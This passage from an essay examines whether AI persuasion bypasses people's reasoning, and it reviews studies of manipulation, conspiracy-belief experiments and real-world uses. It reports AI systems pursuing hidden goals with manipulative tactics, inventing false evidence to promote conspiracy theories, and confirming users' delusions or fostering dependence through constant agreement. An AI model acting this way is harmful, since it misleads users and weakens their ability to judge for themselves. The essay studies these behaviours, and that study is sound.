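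The requirement that the process be the person's own handles hypnosis better. On this theory, people come to own their ordinary ways of deciding as they grow up, by learning that their choices affect the world and that others may fairly praise or resent them for those choices. Nobody comes to own a forgotten hypnotic instruction in this way. Pereboom, in *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin*, describes how Fischer applies ownership to an example about a man called Plum. Fischer denies that Plum is responsible when someone manipulates him directly, but thinks he can be when someone only designed him at the start of his life. Eight months with a companion app fall between these two cases, so ownership doesn't clearly settle the teacher's case.

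Tony, a counterexample invented by Todd and Tognazzini, is a more helpful comparison for the teacher. Tony slaps you to amuse a friend. He can see that anyone else's pain would be a reason not to slap them, but he cannot see yours that way. His grasp of reasons is otherwise regular, so he seems to meet the conditions for guidance control even though he couldn't recognise the one reason that mattered. If Fischer and Ravizza reply that his pattern is too strange to count, they must also excuse him when he slaps people whose pain he does recognise as a reason. Todd and Tognazzini consider repairing the account by requiring that people can recognise the reason that actually applies.

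Suppose a friend tells the teacher that his father has pneumonia. If the teacher books a train to visit him, he still responds to reasons, however the app has changed his principles. If he stays at home because his father was cruel to him, he may also be responding to reasons, since he can see the reason to go but thinks the cruelty outweighs it. But if he would visit any sick colleague and can't see why his father's illness matters, the app may have given him a blind spot like Tony's, which general tests of his reasoning wouldn't reveal.

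Whether the voter is in control depends on where the process begins. She is in control, at least until she gets tired, if the process consists only of her thinking about the facts in front of her, but not if it includes the chatbot's choice of facts, because she would have come to support the runway even if it had many serious drawbacks. The wider process is better for judging a persuader. Otherwise, anybody who controlled what people heard could lead them to any conclusion, and they would still count as being in control.

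An objection from the opposite side is that people can govern themselves without responding to reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Othello, who would still be the author of Desdemona's murder if jealousy had made him deaf to every reason against it. The example is persuasive about blame, but Othello is also the victim of a persuader, Iago, who feeds him insinuations and plants a handkerchief. It seems natural to hold Othello responsible for the murder and still say that Iago bypassed his judgement. If so, a person can be responsible for an act without having deliberative control over it.

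### Other people

Relational theories add social conditions for autonomy. *Reconsidering Relational Autonomy* (Baumann, 2008) distinguishes a causal version, on which relationships help people develop and exercise autonomy, from a constitutive version, on which having the right social environment or standing is part of what autonomy is. The constitutive version has trouble with a dissident who still thinks for herself under censorship, since it implies that she lacks autonomy merely because of where she lives.

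Many relational theorists emphasise self-respect and self-trust. The student needs some self-trust even to follow Euclid's proof, because a girl who has learned that maths isn't for her may accept it on the chatbot's authority without checking it. The people around the volunteer make little difference while the suggestion is working, though her friend's question might start her wondering. Other people matter a great deal for the teacher, because his father and his old friends were the most likely to question his new values, and he has stopped seeing at least one of them.

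A neighbour who opposes the runway could give the voter most of the missing facts, unless the neighbour has been talking to the same chatbot. Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, worries about this kind of influence across a whole society. People may need AI to cope with the number of decisions they face, but if a few systems frame everyone's choices, people lose the variety of independent judgements that lets them correct one another. He proposes systems that ask users questions, as Socrates did, instead of steering them towards an answer.

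### What each theory would have researchers measure

| Theory | What to measure | Who could mislead the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Endorsement | Whether people are glad, weeks later, that they changed their minds | Someone whose persuader also produced the gladness |
| History | Whether they accept the change after seeing the persuader's instructions and what it left out | Someone who resents having learned a truth from a sales pitch |
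| Responsiveness to reasons | Whether they would have refused if the case had been worse | Someone who weighs reasons well but hears only those the persuader selects |
| Relational | Whether they can consult other people, and do | Someone who thinks carefully alone |

Responsiveness to reasons fits the question of override most directly, and the quiz with Claude 3.5 Sonnet measured something like it. On average, the truth still affected people's answers, but we can't tell from an average whether it did so for every person.

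Measuring only how people respond to reasons would miss a persuader that changes what they count as a reason. An app could make the teacher shrewd and attentive about his own advantage but leave him no longer caring about anybody else. He would still respond to many reasons and endorse his values, and only his history would show that the app had changed him. It would therefore be worth having evidence both of how people respond to reasons and of how they came to hold their values.

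### Does control come in degrees?

Two friends promised to collect you from the airport, and neither turned up. Marcia was depressed and had trouble getting off the couch. Thomas wanted to watch a film. Coates and Swenson (2012), in *Reasons-responsiveness and degrees of responsibility*, point out that both would have gone for a million dollars or to escape a fire, so both meet Fischer and Ravizza's standard for reactivity. Yet Marcia seems less to blame. Coates and Swenson explain this by how much the situation would have had to change for each of them to go. Thomas would have gone if the film had been slightly duller, whereas Marcia would have needed a drastic change.

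Receptivity varies too. In another of Coates and Swenson's examples, a 14-year-old and a 37-year-old each rob a shop, and noticing a security camera would have deterred either of them. The teenager is still less responsible, because she has a weaker grasp of the moral reasons against robbery. Coates and Swenson conclude that responsibility comes in degrees. Fischer and Ravizza instead treat responsibility as something people either have or lack, though they accept that blame can be greater or smaller.

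Researchers could use the same idea to compare persuaders. Suppose a leaflet, a good salesperson and a strong AI each recommend a savings account, and researchers raise the annual fee until half the customers refuse. Half might refuse at £20 with the leaflet, £60 with the salesperson and £400 with the AI. Customers respond less well to the fee in each case than in the one before, but there is no fee at which they lose control, so a regulator who wanted a threshold at, say, £200 would have to choose it.

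At the far end, though, there is a limit that nobody has to choose, where no reason of this kind would make a difference, not even a fee larger than the customers' savings. Fischer and Ravizza's minimum for reactivity is close to that limit, because a person meets it if there is a single situation in which they would have acted on a reason. This minimum is precise but low, and even Fred meets it. Their standard for receptivity is less precise, since they call the amount of regularity to require "a matter of judgment".

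Control that comes in degrees could still fall suddenly. If half the customers refused one AI when the fee reached £400, but no fee would make them refuse its successor, that would be a change in kind, and researchers could discover it. If the fee at which half of them refuse rises steadily from one model to the next, any threshold short of complete override is a convention.

Philosophers have not found a natural minimum either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, when they try to state the least that self-government requires, they tend to describe what it takes to act at all. If an addict's craving simply bypasses him, his behavior starts to resemble the outbursts of someone with Tourette's syndrome, which aren't actions. But the addict does act, often with careful planning, and so do the voter and the teacher.

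A threshold set by convention can still be sensible. Judgement matures gradually, but the law sets a minimum age for signing contracts because courts need a definite answer. The EU's ban on techniques that "appreciably" impair people's ability to decide similarly leaves regulators and judges to choose how much impairment is too much. They may reasonably require that people have more control when deciding on a mortgage than when choosing a film.

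## Whether AI persuasion works through the listener's reasons

Much of the worry about AI persuasion concerns the AI's methods, especially whether it manipulates people, rather than the listener's deliberative control. On most accounts, manipulation bypasses or impairs a person's reasoning, so an AI that persuaded mainly by manipulation would be more likely to override that control than one that persuaded mainly with evidence. But philosophers disagree about what manipulation is, and the fact-heavy persuasion that AI does best counts as manipulation under some definitions but not others.

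### Three definitions of manipulation

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as influencing someone's decisions "intentionally and covertly" by exploiting weaknesses in how they decide (quoted in Kong, 2025, *Persuasion and Safety in the Era of Generative AI*). A betting app would fit this definition if it offered a free bet at the hour when its records show that a user gambles carelessly.

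Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, discusses counterexamples to the view that influence stops being manipulation once the victim notices it. An estate agent may fill a house with the smell of fresh cookies before a viewing, and buyers can know exactly what the agent is doing and still be swayed. Some companies make cancelling a subscription so tiresome that customers give up, even though they usually know why it is tiresome. Klenk also objects on moral grounds that this view makes training victims to notice manipulation the natural remedy, when it might be better to regulate the manipulator.

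A second definition, that manipulation bypasses reason, is too broad. If you ask a stranger on a station platform whether the train stops at Crewe, you will probably believe the answer without thinking about it, and the stranger hasn't manipulated you. People get most of their knowledge of history and medicine in much the same way. The definition also leaves out real cases of manipulation, such as peer pressure. A teenager who drinks because his friends will otherwise drop him may be reasoning accurately about the consequences of refusing.

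A defender could reply that trust in testimony doesn't bypass reason, because you would doubt the stranger if he were obviously drunk. This reply replaces conscious thought with responsiveness to reasons as the test. It handles the station platform case fairly well, but not the case of the teenager, who is also responding to a reason.

The philosopher Robert Noggle defines manipulation as trying to give someone a faulty mental state, meaning a belief, desire or feeling that they shouldn't have by the standards for such states. A scammer who texts a mother while posing as her son, for example, wants her to have a false belief. The definition also distinguishes manipulative uses of guilt from legitimate ones. A friend who makes you feel guilty about a cruel remark you made may only be helping you see what you did, whereas one who makes you feel guilty when you did nothing wrong is manipulating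 you.

Pressure is harder to fit into an account of manipulation based on mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* lists continual nagging among tactics that people could reasonably call manipulation. Someone who gives in to nagging may not have made a mistake, since stopping it may be worth giving in. Noggle has revised his account partly to cover pressure.

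The larger difficulty for AI is that Noggle's definition requires an intention. Suppose a company's software tests many versions of a web page and keeps whichever sells most. The winning version may be full of tricks that nobody at the company intended. Klenk therefore proposes that influence is manipulative when it aims to be effective and the method wasn't chosen in order to show people reasons. A fraudster who would use any method that worked is indifferent to whether it shows people reasons, and so is software that keeps whatever sells.

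These definitions give different results for the earlier example of a chatbot that wins a voter over to a new runway with 300 true but one-sided facts. The chatbot manipulates her under the first definition, because she can't see how the facts were selected. It probably doesn't bypass her reason, as long as she understands and weighs each fact. Under Noggle's definition, the answer depends on whether whoever instructed the chatbot wanted her to have a lopsided picture. Under Klenk's, the chatbot manipulates her if it picked those facts only because they would persuade her. A reward model that always selects the draft most likely to persuade seems to meet Klenk's description, even when that draft is true and relevant.

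Researchers therefore can't tell from transcripts alone whether such persuasion is manipulation. But they can study narrower questions, such as whether recognisably manipulative tactics make an AI more persuasive and whether the truth of the AI's case matters to listeners.

### Do manipulative tactics make AI more persuasive?

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine experiments that Google DeepMind ran with Gemini 3 Pro and 10,101 participants, one for each combination of subject (public policy, finance or health) and country (the UK, the US or India).

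Participants gave an opinion, then either exchanged at least five messages with the AI or read a set of flip cards, and then gave their opinion again. In the finance experiments, for example, they divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one. In the health experiments, they chose between two invented supplements, such as a sleeping tablet that works within 20 minutes but leaves some people groggy and a gentler one that can take 90 minutes. They could then act on their opinion, for instance by investing a bonus or signing a petition.

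The AI always had a hidden goal, such as moving people towards the risky fund. Some participants talked to a version instructed to pursue the goal using particular manipulative tactics. Others talked to a version whose instructions didn't mention the tactics and forbade deception and invented information. The flip cards also favoured one side, so the study compares the AI with other one-sided material rather than with no persuasion.

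Another AI model searched the policy conversations for eight tactics:

- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear
- maligning an out-group
- raising doubts about the people and institutions around the listener
- raising doubts about the listener's own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

It found at least one manipulative technique in 30.3% of replies from the version instructed to manipulate, and in 8.8% of replies from the other version. Appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and maligning were the most common.

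The table shows how many of the people who initially leaned away from the persuader's side ended up on it.

| Subject | Flip cards | AI without instructions to manipulate | AI with instructions to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

In the policy experiments, the instructions more than tripled the rate of manipulative replies but made no significant difference to opinions, petitions or donations. In finance, they made a difference on one of four measures. Among people who already leaned the AI's way or were neutral, 49% moved at least half the remaining distance towards its side with the instructions, compared with 42% without them.

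Health was the exception. There, the version instructed to manipulate persuaded significantly more people, but its tactics may not be the reason. It was also free to make things up, while the other version wasn't, and there is little to say about an invented supplement without doing so. Participants rated the more restricted version only 2.8 out of 5 for knowledge of health, compared with more than 4 for finance and policy. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that Gemini's built-in safeguards on health topics may also have made it less engaging. They didn't count tactics in the health conversations, so it isn't known how manipulative those were.

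The large effect in finance may be fairly innocent. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a conversation let people get further into the technical details than the cards did. The effect on behaviour was smaller. About 60% of people who talked to either version invested some of their bonus, compared with 52% of those who read the cards.

People changed less in conversations where the AI appealed to fear or guilt, and more in those where it maligned an out-group or raised doubts about the people and institutions around the listener. The AI may have tried guilt mainly on people who were already refusing, so these correlations don't show that guilt backfires. Akbulut and colleagues also tested many correlations without adjusting for the number of tests, so some could be due to chance.

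The counts are rough. The AI judge was right about 95% of clear examples but agreed with human labellers on only 57% of difficult ones. When the researchers asked experts to label some of the difficult replies, they agreed with laypeople no more often than chance would predict. Klenk's argument helps explain why, since the same sentence, "you promised to give it to me!", can be a guilt trip or a fair reminder.

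The results also varied by country. Participants in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. For example, they were more likely to act on policy and health, but fewer of them became firmer in a view they already leaned towards. A threshold found in one country might therefore not exist in another.

Gemini seems not to have needed these eight tactics to persuade people, at least on policy. That doesn't mean people were reasoning well. One-sided selection of facts isn't on the list, and both versions had a hidden goal, so Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum might well call both manipulative.

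### Arguing people out of conspiracy theories

Conspiracy theories are a useful test of whether listeners respond to reasons, because many psychologists thought that believers didn't. On this view, people believe a conspiracy theory because it meets a need, such as certainty or control, so evidence against it has little effect. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, suspected instead that believers had never heard evidence that answered their particular arguments.

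Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and explained why. GPT-4 Turbo then tried to talk them out of it in three rounds of messages, which took about eight minutes on average. In the original analysis, the conversation reduced belief by 16.8 points out of 100 in the first experiment and 12.3 in the second, relative to the control groups. In the first experiment, 27% of those who discussed their theory with the AI no longer leaned towards believing it, compared with 2% of the control group. The effect hadn't faded significantly after two months.

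A professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the AI's claims as true and none as false, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*. Even people who called the theory extremely important to their worldview moved by about 6 points.

The journal Science later published Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, which says that the researchers had screened participants inconsistently and that an error in merging code had put stray rows into the public data. Costello, Pennycook and Rand released corrected data in September 2026. The main analyses now include 2,044 people instead of the 2,190 first reported, but belief still falls by about 20% and the effect still lasts two months. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the results in two experiments of their own (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk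 conspiracy theories*).

People gave up doubtful beliefs when they heard accurate evidence. Taken alone, these results are encouraging about human reason, but we would see the same results if people gave up beliefs whenever a fluent machine produced a lot of evidence, accurate or not.

### Arguing people into them

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this in four experiments, reported in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. In the experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and the AI was randomly assigned to argue for or against it. An automated fact-check classified 91% of the theories as false, so when the AI argued for a theory, it was nearly always arguing for something false.

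| Model | Change in belief when arguing for the theory | Change when arguing against it | Share of its claims for the theory that were false |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | +13.6 | −12.1 | 27% |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 23% |
| GPT-4o with instructions to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 41% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 89% |

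Except when GPT-4o had to be accurate, it was about as persuasive overall when it argued for the false side as when it argued for the true side. People who heard it promote a theory rated its arguments as stronger than did people who heard it argue against one, and they thought it no more biased. These results would not occur if its persuasiveness depended on whether its claims were true.

Instructing GPT-4o to be accurate barely changed how well it argued against the theories but cut its success in promoting them by more than half. Part of this drop came from the about 15% of conversations in which the AI, while looking for accurate evidence, didn't argue for the theory and often argued against it. Even when it did argue for the theory, its effect was only 64% of the standard model's.

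So people did respond to the quality of the evidence they were shown, and the true side had better evidence when neither side could invent any. But they couldn't tell when the AI was inventing evidence. Even someone who reasons perfectly will reach false conclusions from forged documents. This matters for override because that person could still protect herself by checking the documents, whereas someone whose reasoning had stopped working could not.

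That hopeful interpretation has limits. Standard GPT-4o still raised belief in the theories by 11.5 points in the quarter of conversations where its claims were most accurate. An AI can mislead with true facts by leaving out context, and checking each fact separately won't reveal the omission.

The averages also don't show that large changes in belief were more common when the AI argued for the truth. With the version of GPT-4o that had no safeguards, 16% of people moved by at least 40 points when it argued against their false theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it. Many people still moved slightly towards the theory when the AI argued for it.

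One participant began 49% confident that the government uses aircraft trails to control behaviour. After talking to standard GPT-4o, which supplied invented evidence, the participant was 99% confident. A second conversation corrected the false claims, and confidence fell to 10%. Across everyone who had heard the version without safeguards promote a theory, the correction left belief about 6 points lower than at the start. Learning that the AI had misled them gave people a good reason to change their minds again, so the reversal is further evidence that their new beliefs still responded to reasons. But the correction was immediate and complete, which is rare outside a laboratory.

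GPT-5.2 isn't in the table because it mostly refused to promote the theories. When told to argue for them, it usually argued against them, and belief in them fell by 14 points. Whether AI persuasion favours the truth therefore depends partly on the developer.

In the experiment with these newer models, people were more careful about what they would say in public than about what they said they believed. After the AI argued against a theory, the proportion of participants willing to share a post supporting it fell by about 24 percentage points. After Claude argued for a theory, private belief rose by 23 points, but the proportion willing to share a supporting post rose by only about 9 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Costello and colleagues suggest that people take more care when a false claim could damage their reputation. If so, participants hadn't used all their judgement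 when they rated their belief on the slider.

### More evidence, or just more of it

The number of claims predicted how far listeners' views moved, even though the contest with expert humans made clear that listeners can't check a few dozen claims during a conversation. They may be reasoning normally, and moving further because thirty points in favour of a policy make a better case than ten. Or they may have stopped following the details and be relying on the rule of thumb that anyone with so much to say is probably right.

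Psychologists have long distinguished these possibilities. In dual-process theories, people can think a message through or rely on quick cues, such as the speaker's confidence or the message's length. In the heuristic-systematic model, which Kong summarises, people prefer to rely on cues unless the subject interests them.

The basic method is to vary the quality of the arguments. Strong arguments should persuade people much more than weak ones if they are thinking about the arguments, but quality should matter little if they are going by a cue, such as the number of arguments. In a well-known 1984 experiment, the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo gave students either three or nine arguments for a proposed university exam, all strong or all weak. Students who expected to take the exam found nine strong arguments more persuasive than three, but nine weak arguments no more persuasive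 than three. Students the exam wouldn't affect found nine arguments more persuasive than three, whether the arguments were strong or weak.

The opportunity to think matters as well. In 1976 Petty, Gary Wells and Timothy Brock had students listen to strong or weak arguments while doing another task. As the task became more distracting, strong arguments became less persuasive and weak ones more persuasive, so the quality of the arguments made less difference. Limiting people's time should have a similar effect.

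The same method could be applied to AI. In an invented example, a chatbot argues for moving a town's hospital to a new site, and researchers control the number and strength of its claims. The figures are persuasive effects in percentage points.

| The chatbot's case | If listeners weigh the claims | If listeners go by the number of claims |
|---|---|---|
| 10 strong claims | 7 | 7 |
| 30 strong claims | 11 | 11 |
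| 10 weak claims | 2 | 7 |
| 30 weak claims | 2 | 11 |

An experiment with only strong claims couldn't distinguish between the two explanations. If listeners relied on the number of claims because they had no time to do anything else, giving them an evening with the transcript should make the right-hand column more like the middle one.

An argument can be strong without being accurate. "The new hospital will save 40 lives a year" is a stronger argument than "the new hospital will have a bigger car park", even if the first claim is made up and the second is true. A listener who weighed every claim carefully, but didn't know the number was invented, would still be persuaded by it. The finding that inaccurate claims persuade about as well as accurate ones therefore doesn't show that people are counting claims instead of thinking about them.

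Neither the contest with experts nor the two-way conspiracy experiments varied the strength of arguments separately from their number, so the evidence for either explanation is indirect. Some of it is evidence against the idea that people simply defer to a machine. Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, studied 1,802 Republicans who believed that fraud had affected the 2020 election. Conversations with AI reduced their confidence in these claims more than a plain statement that the claims were wrong did. PsyPost reported that conspiracy beliefs also weakened when people didn't realise they were talking to an AI.

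Dual-process researchers have generally found that opinions last longer when people have thought them through, so how long the effects last is another clue. The reduction in conspiracy beliefs lasted two months, whereas less than half of the effect on British political opinions remained after one month. People in the conspiracy experiments had more reason to think, because they were hearing answers to their own arguments about something they believed. Those in the political experiments were often rating policies they may never have cared about, as were the 1984 students who were swayed by the sheer number of arguments. If that explains the difference, long lists of claims may be less persuasive when listeners are deciding what to do with their own savings.

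## Persuasion outside experiments

Unlike the listeners in the experiments, voters and social media users have not agreed to read what a persuader writes. AI has so far influenced them much less than one would expect from its lead over champion debaters. But a small number of people who talk to chatbots at great length end up with beliefs that lead them to lose money or friends.

### The 2026 midterm elections

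American political groups spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms, more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure (Deck, 2026, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*). Republican-affiliated groups were responsible for 90% of the ads, and the Republicans lost badly. *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026) reports that Republican strategists think campaigns are still learning to use the technology. James Talarico, one of the candidates most targeted by deepfakes, won the Senate race in Texas.

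Tadepalli concludes from evidence like this that AI's success in experiments doesn't carry over to real life. He argues that if the ads had changed minds late in the campaign, Republicans should have done better than their polls, which would have missed part of the swing. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. The timing of the spending fits his argument. Wesleyan Media Project's *GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows* (2026) put the total at $137 million in mid-October, so more than a quarter of the money seems to have come in the last few weeks.

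But the polls are weak evidence about persuasion. Morris (2026), in *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did*, found that national polls in the last three weeks had Democrats about 9 points ahead, when they were on course to win by about 14. He attributes most of the error to pollsters' guesses about who would vote, so the gap is little help in judging whether anyone changed their mind in October. If the ads had won the Republicans an extra point, it would have been undetectable in an error that size.

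Campaign ads made with AI are still political ads, which rarely move many votes whoever makes them. They may even be less effective if viewers can tell that AI was used. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* describes research by a consultants' association in which voters were significantly more distrustful of videos that carried an AI disclaimer, though viewers may still be moved by a video they distrust.

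### How many voters the chatbots reached

Chatbots that text voters are closer to what the experiments tested. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes how Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, used them. Parsi is "pretty against AI" but wanted voters to feel that someone was listening. Tadepalli reports one campaign's results from the same article: only 1.7% of the voters it targeted replied, and 10–20% of those stayed in the conversation for an hour or more.

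Other campaigns had similar trouble. In a race for Wisconsin's Supreme Court, a chatbot texted more than 1.1 million supposedly undecided voters, and just over 10,000 (about 0.9%) replied, according to figures its operators gave Wisconsin Public Radio. One texting firm claims that 5–10% of people reply and that 10–20% of those exchange ten or more texts (WNYC's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*). The firm counted 20,000 to 30,000 conversations from 2.5 million texts.

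Suppose a campaign texts a million voters and gets the response rates Tadepalli reports, so about 17,000 reply and at most 3,400 have a long conversation. In the American election experiment, a conversation with the pro-Harris chatbot raised the share of people choosing her by about 2 points. At that rate, the long conversations would win about 70 votes. If nobody could refuse the chatbot after talking to it for an hour, it would still win at most 3,400 votes, or 0.34% of the people texted. Neither result would be visible in the national polls, so we couldn't tell from the election whether the chatbot was weakly persuasive or irresistible but rarely used.

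Ignoring a text is an effective way to resist persuasion. But most people ignore texts from unknown numbers whoever sends them, and nobody learned whether these voters could have resisted persuasion during an hour of conversation.

Voters could also go to a chatbot themselves, but in a May survey of 1,892 registered voters, only 15% said they were likely to use one to learn about candidates, compared with 68% for news articles (Caucus AI, *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?*, 2026). Simon thinks the main difficulty is getting people's attention, and cites an estimate that persuading one voter, including the cost of reaching people, costs $48–75 with AI and $100 with traditional methods. AI conversations cost almost nothing to produce, so most of the $48–75 presumably pays for attention.

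### Propaganda and fraud

Covert influence operations, in which governments or their contractors pose as ordinary users, have also struggled to find an audience. Investigators grade them on the six-level Breakout Scale by how far their material spreads beyond the accounts that post it. Tadepalli relies on OpenAI's first report on operations that used ChatGPT. None of those operations got above the second level, and some had AI write replies to their own posts, as The Decoder reported at the time.

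More recent cases are mostly similar. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes Chinese accounts that blamed data centres for high electricity prices. OpenAI found no sign that the campaign had spread, and put a related campaign about tariffs at the lowest level. A Russian operation did somewhat better by inventing a think tank and filling its website with other people's research. Its Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) places the operation at the lower end of the third level, which is for operations with some signs of reaching real audiences.

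These grades measure reach, so even a very persuasive post gets the lowest grade if nobody sees it. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) reports that some posts from one AI-generated batch got tens of thousands of views while others got almost none, probably because some of the accounts posting them were far more popular. OpenAI sees only the operations that use its models and that it catches. The same publication describes a Chinese programme with hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts, which seems to have relied partly on models running on its own computers.

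Fraud looks different, because a fraudster can profit by persuading only a tiny share of the people he reaches. OpenAI describes one scheme that targeted ads for a fake dating service at Indonesian men interested in golf and yachts. The ads led to a chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist. Human staff, using ChatGPT to write and translate, then pressed each man to pay for a series of "tasks" at rising prices. OpenAI thinks the scheme was probably defrauding hundreds of people a month, though its evidence comes mainly from the scammers' own messages.

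These men acted against their own interests, which is more than participants had to do in any of the persuasion experiments. But human swindlers got people to do this long before AI, and nobody knows how many men chatted to the receptionist and left. The scheme shows that AI can help with harmful persuasion once somebody is paying attention, but not how much the victims' resistance mattered.

### The Reddit experiment and Forethought's estimate

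Users of r/ChangeMyView ask others to argue with them, so persuaders there already have their attention. That may be why the Zurich researchers' covert experiment was so much more successful than the campaign chatbots. But its 98th-percentile result compares persuaders with one another, so it does not measure whether users with good reasons to keep their opinion could do so.

The experiment was a serious ethical failure. The forum's users hadn't agreed to take part, and they couldn't withdraw from a study they didn't know about. Besides the invented rape victim and trauma counsellor, Linch mentions an account posing as a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. A user who confided in the "counsellor" could have been harmed without the researchers finding out. The researchers scrapped the study after a backlash, which makes the result harder for other scientists to check. They could have asked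 users beforehand to accept occasional undisclosed AI replies, but those who agreed would have been more alert than usual.

In an essay for Forethought, a research organisation, Linch's best guess is that in September 2026 AI was between the median human and the median professional at persuasion. Experiments suggest it was at the top of that range or above it, and they may understate what the models can do because researchers can't ethically use every method that works. Linch is moderately uncertain, but gives more weight to how little AI persuasion seems to have achieved outside the laboratory.

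That judgement is easier to accept given how broadly Linch defines persuasion. The definition includes capturing attention, building relationships and founding ideologies, so a chatbot that can't get voters to answer a text is a poor persuader by this definition, though it may still be highly persuasive to the few who do answer. Those few matter more to the question of override, and the elections provide very little evidence about them.

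### Conversations in which people may lose control

The best evidence about long conversations comes from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of how people already use chatbots. The team of four, which includes two Anthropic researchers, analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for "disempowerment", by which they mean that a conversation leaves people with false beliefs, with value judgements that aren't really their own, or acting against their values.

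To protect privacy, the researchers had AI models read the conversations. One model filtered out irrelevant ones, such as purely technical requests, and a stronger model rated the rest from "none" to "severe". On a test set, over 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's. The ratings mostly concern the potential for harm, because a single transcript rarely reveals what someone values. The researchers looked separately for signs that harm had occurred, such as regret or actions based on a false belief.

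| Type of distortion | What a severe case looks like | Severe potential | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | The AI confirms a delusion or supplies invented information | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Value judgement | The user systematically leaves moral judgements to the AI | 0.01–0.076% | None found |
| Action | The user leaves many decisions to the AI, in several parts of life | 0.01–0.076% | 0.018% |

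The signs of actual harm come from conversations with moderate as well as severe potential for harm. They probably understate the harm, since people who regret following a chatbot's advice may never tell it so. At these rates, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for distorting someone's view of reality.

In some of the worst conversations, which ran for 30 to 50 exchanges or more, users described technical glitches or coincidences at work, and Claude told them these proved that relatives, colleagues or intelligence services were conspiring against them. In other conversations, it agreed that users were prophets or gods. Some people acted on such beliefs by ending relationships or confronting the supposed conspirators, and most of them still held the belief when the conversation ended.

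Others had become dependent on Claude. In one group of conversations, each 40 to more than 300 exchanges long, users consulted Claude on almost every decision, including whether to shower or eat first. Some dismissed therapy or their families as unhelpful and worried about reaching the message limit. About a quarter of conversations with moderate or severe dependence involved people who had no working support from other humans.

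In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, the share of thumbs-up was higher than average for conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion, and for those in which people had apparently adopted false beliefs. It was below average only where there were signs of distorted actions or value judgements, often because the user had expressed regret. Someone who had sent a partner a message that Claude wrote, for example, might say afterwards that it hadn't sounded like them. Asking people whether they are glad they changed their minds would therefore miss many of those who had come to believe something false.

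### Agreeing is different from persuading on purpose

The AI in the persuasion experiments had instructions to move people towards a fixed position, but Claude had no such goal in these conversations. It most often distorted people's view of reality by agreeing with them, and rarely by outright invention. Komissarov describes this as a structural property of the system, which can arise without anyone intending it, because developers train models to produce answers that users approve of, and users approve of agreement. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, a program that scores replies during training, and found that it neither strongly encouraged nor strongly discouraged disempowering replies.

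A chatbot can change people's beliefs even by agreeing with them. Suppose a husband and wife separately ask the same chatbot whether he is to blame for their arguments. On a scale of 0 to 100, she rates her agreement that he is at 60, and he rates his at 40. The chatbot tells each of them that they are right, and their ratings move to 90 and 10. Each rating has changed by 30 points, but the average is still 50, so an experiment that measured only the average would find no effect.

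A careful reasoner would learn nothing when a chatbot that agrees with everybody agrees with them. The husband and wife go wrong because each sees only one conversation. They could find out by comparing notes, or by asking the chatbot the same question from the other person's side. They can still reason, but nothing in the conversation prompts them to. In the quiz with paid persuaders, people became more resistant after Claude had argued against answers they were sure of, a warning that users of a chatbot that always agrees never get.

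### Causing a delusion, or feeding one

None of these conversations proves that a chatbot gave a healthy person a delusion. Someone who asks whether the neighbours are spying on him may already have believed it for months. The chatbot might strengthen his belief or make him act on it sooner, or he might have become just as ill without it.

The number of reported cases can't show whether chatbots cause delusions, because so many people use them. Suppose one person in 5,000 develops delusions each year for reasons unrelated to chatbots. Among 800 million users, that would be 160,000 people a year, and many of them would have talked to a chatbot shortly before. Journalists could find many alarming transcripts even if chatbots did no harm.

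Sharma and colleagues found patterns consistent with chatbots feeding delusions. Most of the groups of conversations that distorted reality escalated, with users asking for confirmation, getting it and building on it. Signs of actual harm were also more common among users who were in distress, emotionally attached to the AI or inclined to treat it as an authority. But a delusion may escalate without a chatbot's encouragement, and people in distress may seek out chatbots because they have nobody else to talk to. To measure what the chatbot contributes, researchers would have to compare similar people who happened to get more and less agreeable versions of it.

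Reinforcing a delusion can do as much damage as causing one. If a man would otherwise have kept his suspicion to himself, but a chatbot's agreement leads him to leave his job and confront his neighbours, the chatbot has greatly affected his life even if the suspicion was his own. Its agreement has also made it harder for him to notice reasons to doubt the suspicion.

### Why an average could miss a threshold

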